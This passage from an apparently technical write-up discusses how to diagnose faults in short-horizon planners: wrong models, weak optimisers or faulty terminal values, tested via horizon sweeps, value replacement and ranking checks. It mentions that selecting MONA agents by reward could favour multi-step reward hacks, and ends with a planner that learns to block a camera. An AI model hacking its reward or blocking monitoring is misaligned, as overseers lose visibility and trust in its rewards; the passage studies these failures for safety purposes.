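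A standard learning algorithm with a discount factor of zero defected, as a short-sighted learner should. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Every learner was still short-sighted, but in large populations they often cooperated. Population-based training copied the learners that happened to cooperate because they had higher rewards when it compared them.

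Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. With a discount factor of zero, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly repeats its last action, and the reward is then −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Its estimates can therefore credit cooperation with a reward that came from the previous action.

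These problems are deliberately simple, but the selection effect could occur in MONA training too. If developers trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total recorded reward, they would favour any agent that had happened to learn a multi-step hack. The control-incentive theorem covers only how each agent learns, not how developers choose between agents.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy moves the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that when one learner cooperates, another gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. There, population-based training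 made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

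## How can one tell whether the terminal value is at fault?

A planner that acts badly may have a wrong terminal value, a wrong model, or an optimiser that misses good plans. These faults look alike in the planner's behaviour. A robot that stops short of its target might overvalue its current position, mispredict the effect of its next move, or never sample the plan that would get it there.

### Start with a better plan

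In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng describes a test for a helicopter controller that flies worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is wrong. Otherwise, the engineer uses the controller's cost function to compare the human's flying with the controller's. If the human's cost is lower, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If not, the cost function is wrong, because it rates the controller's worse flying as at least as good as the human's.

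The same comparison works for a single decision by a short-horizon planner. It requires a state where the planner chose badly and a better plan of the same length, made by a person or a slow planner with a long horizon.

| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run the planner with its own model in place of the real system | It succeeds there but fails in reality | Model |
| Score the better plan with the planner's objective | It scores higher than the chosen plan | Optimiser |
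| Score the better plan with the planner's objective | It scores lower, although the model predicts the rewards and endpoints of both plans correctly | Terminal value |

Suppose the chosen plan earns 5 and ends in a state valued at 40, while the better plan earns 3 and ends in a state valued at 38. Their scores are 45 and 41. If the model is right about both plans, the estimated difference in value between the two end states must be off by more than 4. This assumes that the stage rewards measure what the designers want. Several parts can be wrong at once, so the tests need repeating after each repair.

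Ng also suggests replacing one part at a time with a perfect version. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) did this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small gridworld where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Their planner searched every sequence of four moves and scored endpoints with the exact V*, so only the model could cause extra failures. Two models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The first model was wrong only about irrelevant details, while the second also mispredicted things that mattered, such as the agent's position. To test a learned terminal value in the same way, one would combine it with an exact model and a full search.

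Swapping models can also show that the fault lies outside the model. In *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a simulated robot had to cross a room with moving obstacles, using the same planner with four different learned models. The most accurate model had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but their collision rates were similar, at 12% and 14%. The planner's basic objective scored each plan only by the distance from its endpoint to the goal. In a further experiment, adding a cost for passing close to obstacles cut collisions from 26% to 1% with the model unchanged. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and costs change abruptly.

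If the system has a policy network, a quick first check is to run that network without the planner. On eight robot-arm tasks, Spieler and Behnke found that BMPC's policy network succeeded 83% of the time alone and 58% with its usual planner. The difference is uncertain because there were only three training runs per task, but a result like this means that something in the planning step may be making decisions worse.

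### Vary the horizon one step at a time

With an exact model, an exact terminal value and a perfect optimiser, the planner would do equally well at every horizon. If results improve as the horizon grows, the terminal value is probably wrong, because a longer horizon replaces more of its estimate with simulated rewards. If results get worse, the likely cause is the model or the optimiser, which has to choose more actions at longer horizons. Giving the optimiser more time helps only if the optimiser is the problem.

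*Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025) measured these effects in a simulated system that follows a moving target. The per-step error is the distance between the planner's action and the action that would be best in the same state if the rest of the run were fully known. With exact predictions, this error fell exponentially as the horizon grew from 10 to 100 steps. With moderately noisy predictions, it fell at first and then levelled off.

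Nguyen then used a neural network to predict the system's behaviour, costs and targets, and tested it at different stages of training. The table shows how far the planner's total cost was above the optimum.

| Training steps | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 30 | H = 60 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| 500 | 52.6 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 50,000 | 35.9 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

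With the well-trained network, a longer horizon removes nearly all the loss, so the loss at a horizon of 10 came from what the planner assumed about the future beyond that horizon. With the barely trained network, a longer horizon makes the results worse, which suggests that the predictions are at fault. In another experiment, Nguyen attributed a rise in cost at short horizons to the terminal cost, which ignores where the target goes after the plan ends. Replacing the terminal cost would have tested that explanation, but Nguyen did not report doing so.

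Testing a planner only at doubled horizons can miss a faulty terminal value. The planner that waits forever at odd horizons performs perfectly at 2, 4, 8 and 16. *Ultrasound Operator Guidance Using World Modeling and Retrieval Based Action Planning* (2026) tested every horizon from one to eight in a system that guides ultrasound operators. Among the horizons above one, the probe's path backtracked least at around six, which a doubling test would have skipped.

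That study evaluated the path the probe took rather than the plans, which can look fine even when a planner waits forever. For a system that has to settle at a target, α is another check on stability. It is the amount by which the planned cost falls at each step, divided by the stage cost.

Equal results at every horizon don't prove that the terminal value is right. The robot that overvalues the distant charging station goes there at every horizon long enough to include both trips.

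### Replace the terminal value

The most direct test is to change only the terminal value function. An engineer records states from real runs, plans from each state with the original function and again with a replacement, and counts how often the first action changes. If the planner samples plans at random, it should use the same random draws both times, since otherwise some actions will change by chance.

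One test is to replace the terminal value with zero. If this hardly ever changes the action, the original function isn't causing the bad behaviour in the states tested. If the action often changes, the engineer has to run the planner with zero to see whether it performs better or worse. This test reveals little when rewards are rare because, as *VPFlow* (2026) points out, a reward for reaching a goal can't rank plans that all fail to reach it within the horizon.

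**A scaled copy.** Multiplying the function by 0.5 or 2 changes its weight relative to the simulated rewards. This tests how much error in scale a system can tolerate. In the doubling system, for example, a one-step planner needs at least about a quarter of the correct terminal cost to be stable. Scaling can't change anything when all the simulated rewards are zero, as in step-by-step mathematics, because the endpoints stay in the same order.

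One can test the terminal value function by replacing it with a slower, more accurate estimate, which could come from solving a long-horizon problem from every endpoint. If the actions change and the results improve, the original function was at fault. If the results get worse, the original function may have been making up for another error. With the wrong model of the doubling system, for example, even the correct terminal cost leaves the system unstable.

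In *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, Hatch and Boots (2021) compared two terminal costs in the same controller. A path-planning algorithm first built a tree of routes to the goal and calculated the remaining distance from each point. One terminal cost used every point in the tree, and the other used only those on the shortest route. They built 200 trees for simulated robots in four environments and ran the controller five times per tree with each cost.

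With fixed obstacles, both versions failed to reach the goal in about 1% of runs. With moving obstacles that the tree did not include, the failure rate rose sharply for the version that covered only one route and slightly for the other. The terminal cost made little difference until something pushed the robot off its path, so a test that replaces the terminal cost needs to include disturbances.

Their cost figures also show how an average can mislead. In one setting with moving obstacles, the full tree failed much less often but had a slightly higher average cost. The average excluded failed runs and collisions, so it included the high-cost detours that saved the robot but not the failures those detours avoided.

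*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) tested a planner that imitates an expert, first with stage costs alone, then with the terminal value alone, and then with both. With stage costs alone, the planner did better at longer horizons, as expected if the missing terminal value was the problem. But many agents that started facing the wrong way never got back to the expert's route. With the terminal value alone, the planner improved quickly but was very unstable.

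Language-model researchers have run similar tests. *DecoupleSearch* (2025) replaced its value models' rankings with random choices, and performance fell, especially when the choice was among search results. Beating random choice shows only that a value model contains some useful information. Cinquin and colleagues compared the PRM with a stronger alternative, a majority vote among eight answers. The vote was right 71.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the PRM's choice. The language model had produced a right answer for only about 80% of problems, so better selection alone could have added at most about seven percentage points to the PRM's result.

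### Compare predictions with actual returns

An engineer can also check a prediction directly by starting an accurate simulator at the endpoint, running it onward and adding up the rewards. The simulator is necessary because the planner usually changes its plan before it reaches the endpoint. The endpoints should be ones that the planner selected, because it tends to select those that the function overestimates. At random states, overestimates and underestimates may cancel.

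The right policy for these runs depends on what the engineer is testing. To check whether training worked, the engineer should run the policy that the critic was meant to evaluate, as Lin and colleagues did when they measured TD-MPC2's errors. To check whether the critic suits the planner, the engineer should run the planner itself, because it will still be choosing actions after the endpoint.

In the household battery example, the wasteful rule's values correctly predict that following the rule from a full battery at four o'clock will cost 50 + X cents. But a one-hour planner that starts there with these values keeps the charge for the peak, which costs only 20 + X cents. The 30-cent gap is the error that makes the planner waste the charge at three.

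The test should cover the best rejected endpoints as well as the selected ones. At three o'clock, the planner rejects the plan that ends with a full battery, so testing only the selected endpoints would miss this error.

No policy can do better than V* on average. If the planner's average return from an endpoint is reliably higher than the prediction, the prediction underestimates V*. If the return is lower, either the prediction is too high or the planner acted badly after the endpoint.

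A check that takes less work, the *Bellman error*, compares each prediction with the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that it can be small when the value error is large, because the errors in the two predictions can cancel. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the overestimate grows by a factor of 1/γ, or about 1%, per step along a recorded path. The Bellman error is then zero at every step, even though an overestimate of 10 grows to 20 within 69 steps.

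### Check the ranking

The planner only compares endpoints, so average error can be a poor guide to its decisions. Suppose ten plans earn the same simulated reward and end in different states. An estimator that is 10 too high for every endpoint would still lead the planner to the best plan, while one that is exact for eight endpoints and off by 5 for the best two could lead it to a worse one.

| | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
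|---|---|---|---|
| Best endpoint | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Second-best endpoint | 41 | 51 | 46 |
| Other eight endpoints | 10 to 30 | 20 to 40 | 10 to 30 |
| Average error | | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 45 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| True value of the chosen endpoint | | 50 | 41 |

Estimator A always leads to the best choice, while Estimator B leads to one worth 9 less, even though B ranks 98% of pairs correctly. A useful test should therefore focus on the pairs that compete for first place in real decisions and record how much value each wrong choice loses. If the plans' simulated rewards differ, the test should compare their total scores.

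When outcomes are random, it takes many runs to check which of two endpoints with similar values is better. If returns from each endpoint have a standard deviation of 30, reducing the standard error of the difference in mean return to 4.5, half the gap between the best two endpoints, takes about 90 independent runs from each.

Baltussen and colleagues met the same problem in their chemical reactor, where the terminal cost with the lower average error led to the wrong operating point. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) recommends training heuristics to put states in the right order. It argues that ranking needs less data, partly because 1,000 states provide almost 500,000 pairs. But pairs that share a state aren't independent, so the reduction in data may be smaller than that count suggests.

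In the robot experiment in *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang tested possible safety signals by calculating the probability that each would rate a random dangerous state as riskier than a random safe one. Disagreement between learned models scored 0.60, little better than chance, and a predictor trained on past collisions scored 0.97. Penalising disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, while using the predictor lowered it to 14%.

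### Rare states and distant outcomes

A test can easily miss an error that matters only in rare states. If 1,000 randomly chosen decisions contain no wrong choice, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 decisions per run would average three wrong choices per run, and one could be irreversible. Wang, Fan and Huang found that learned models can be systematically wrong about rare events that decide the outcome but barely affect the average error. Engineers can deliberately test unusual states, but only those they think of.

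In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, the PRM's scores also predicted correctness less well on kinds of problems it hadn't been trained on. Testing it only on familiar problems would have overstated its reliability.

Distant outcomes may take too long to observe. At γ = 0.999, a run needs about 4,600 steps before the remaining rewards carry only 1% of the total weight. For a reservoir with hourly decisions, that is more than six months. Stopping earlier and using the terminal value function for the rest would partly test the function against itself. A simulator is faster, but it can leave out the same slow effects that the function misses.

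All these tests also treat the recorded reward as correct. In the gridworld with the camera, the values learned from the recorded reward match the actual returns and correctly rank every pair of endpoints by that reward, but they still lead the planner to block the camera.
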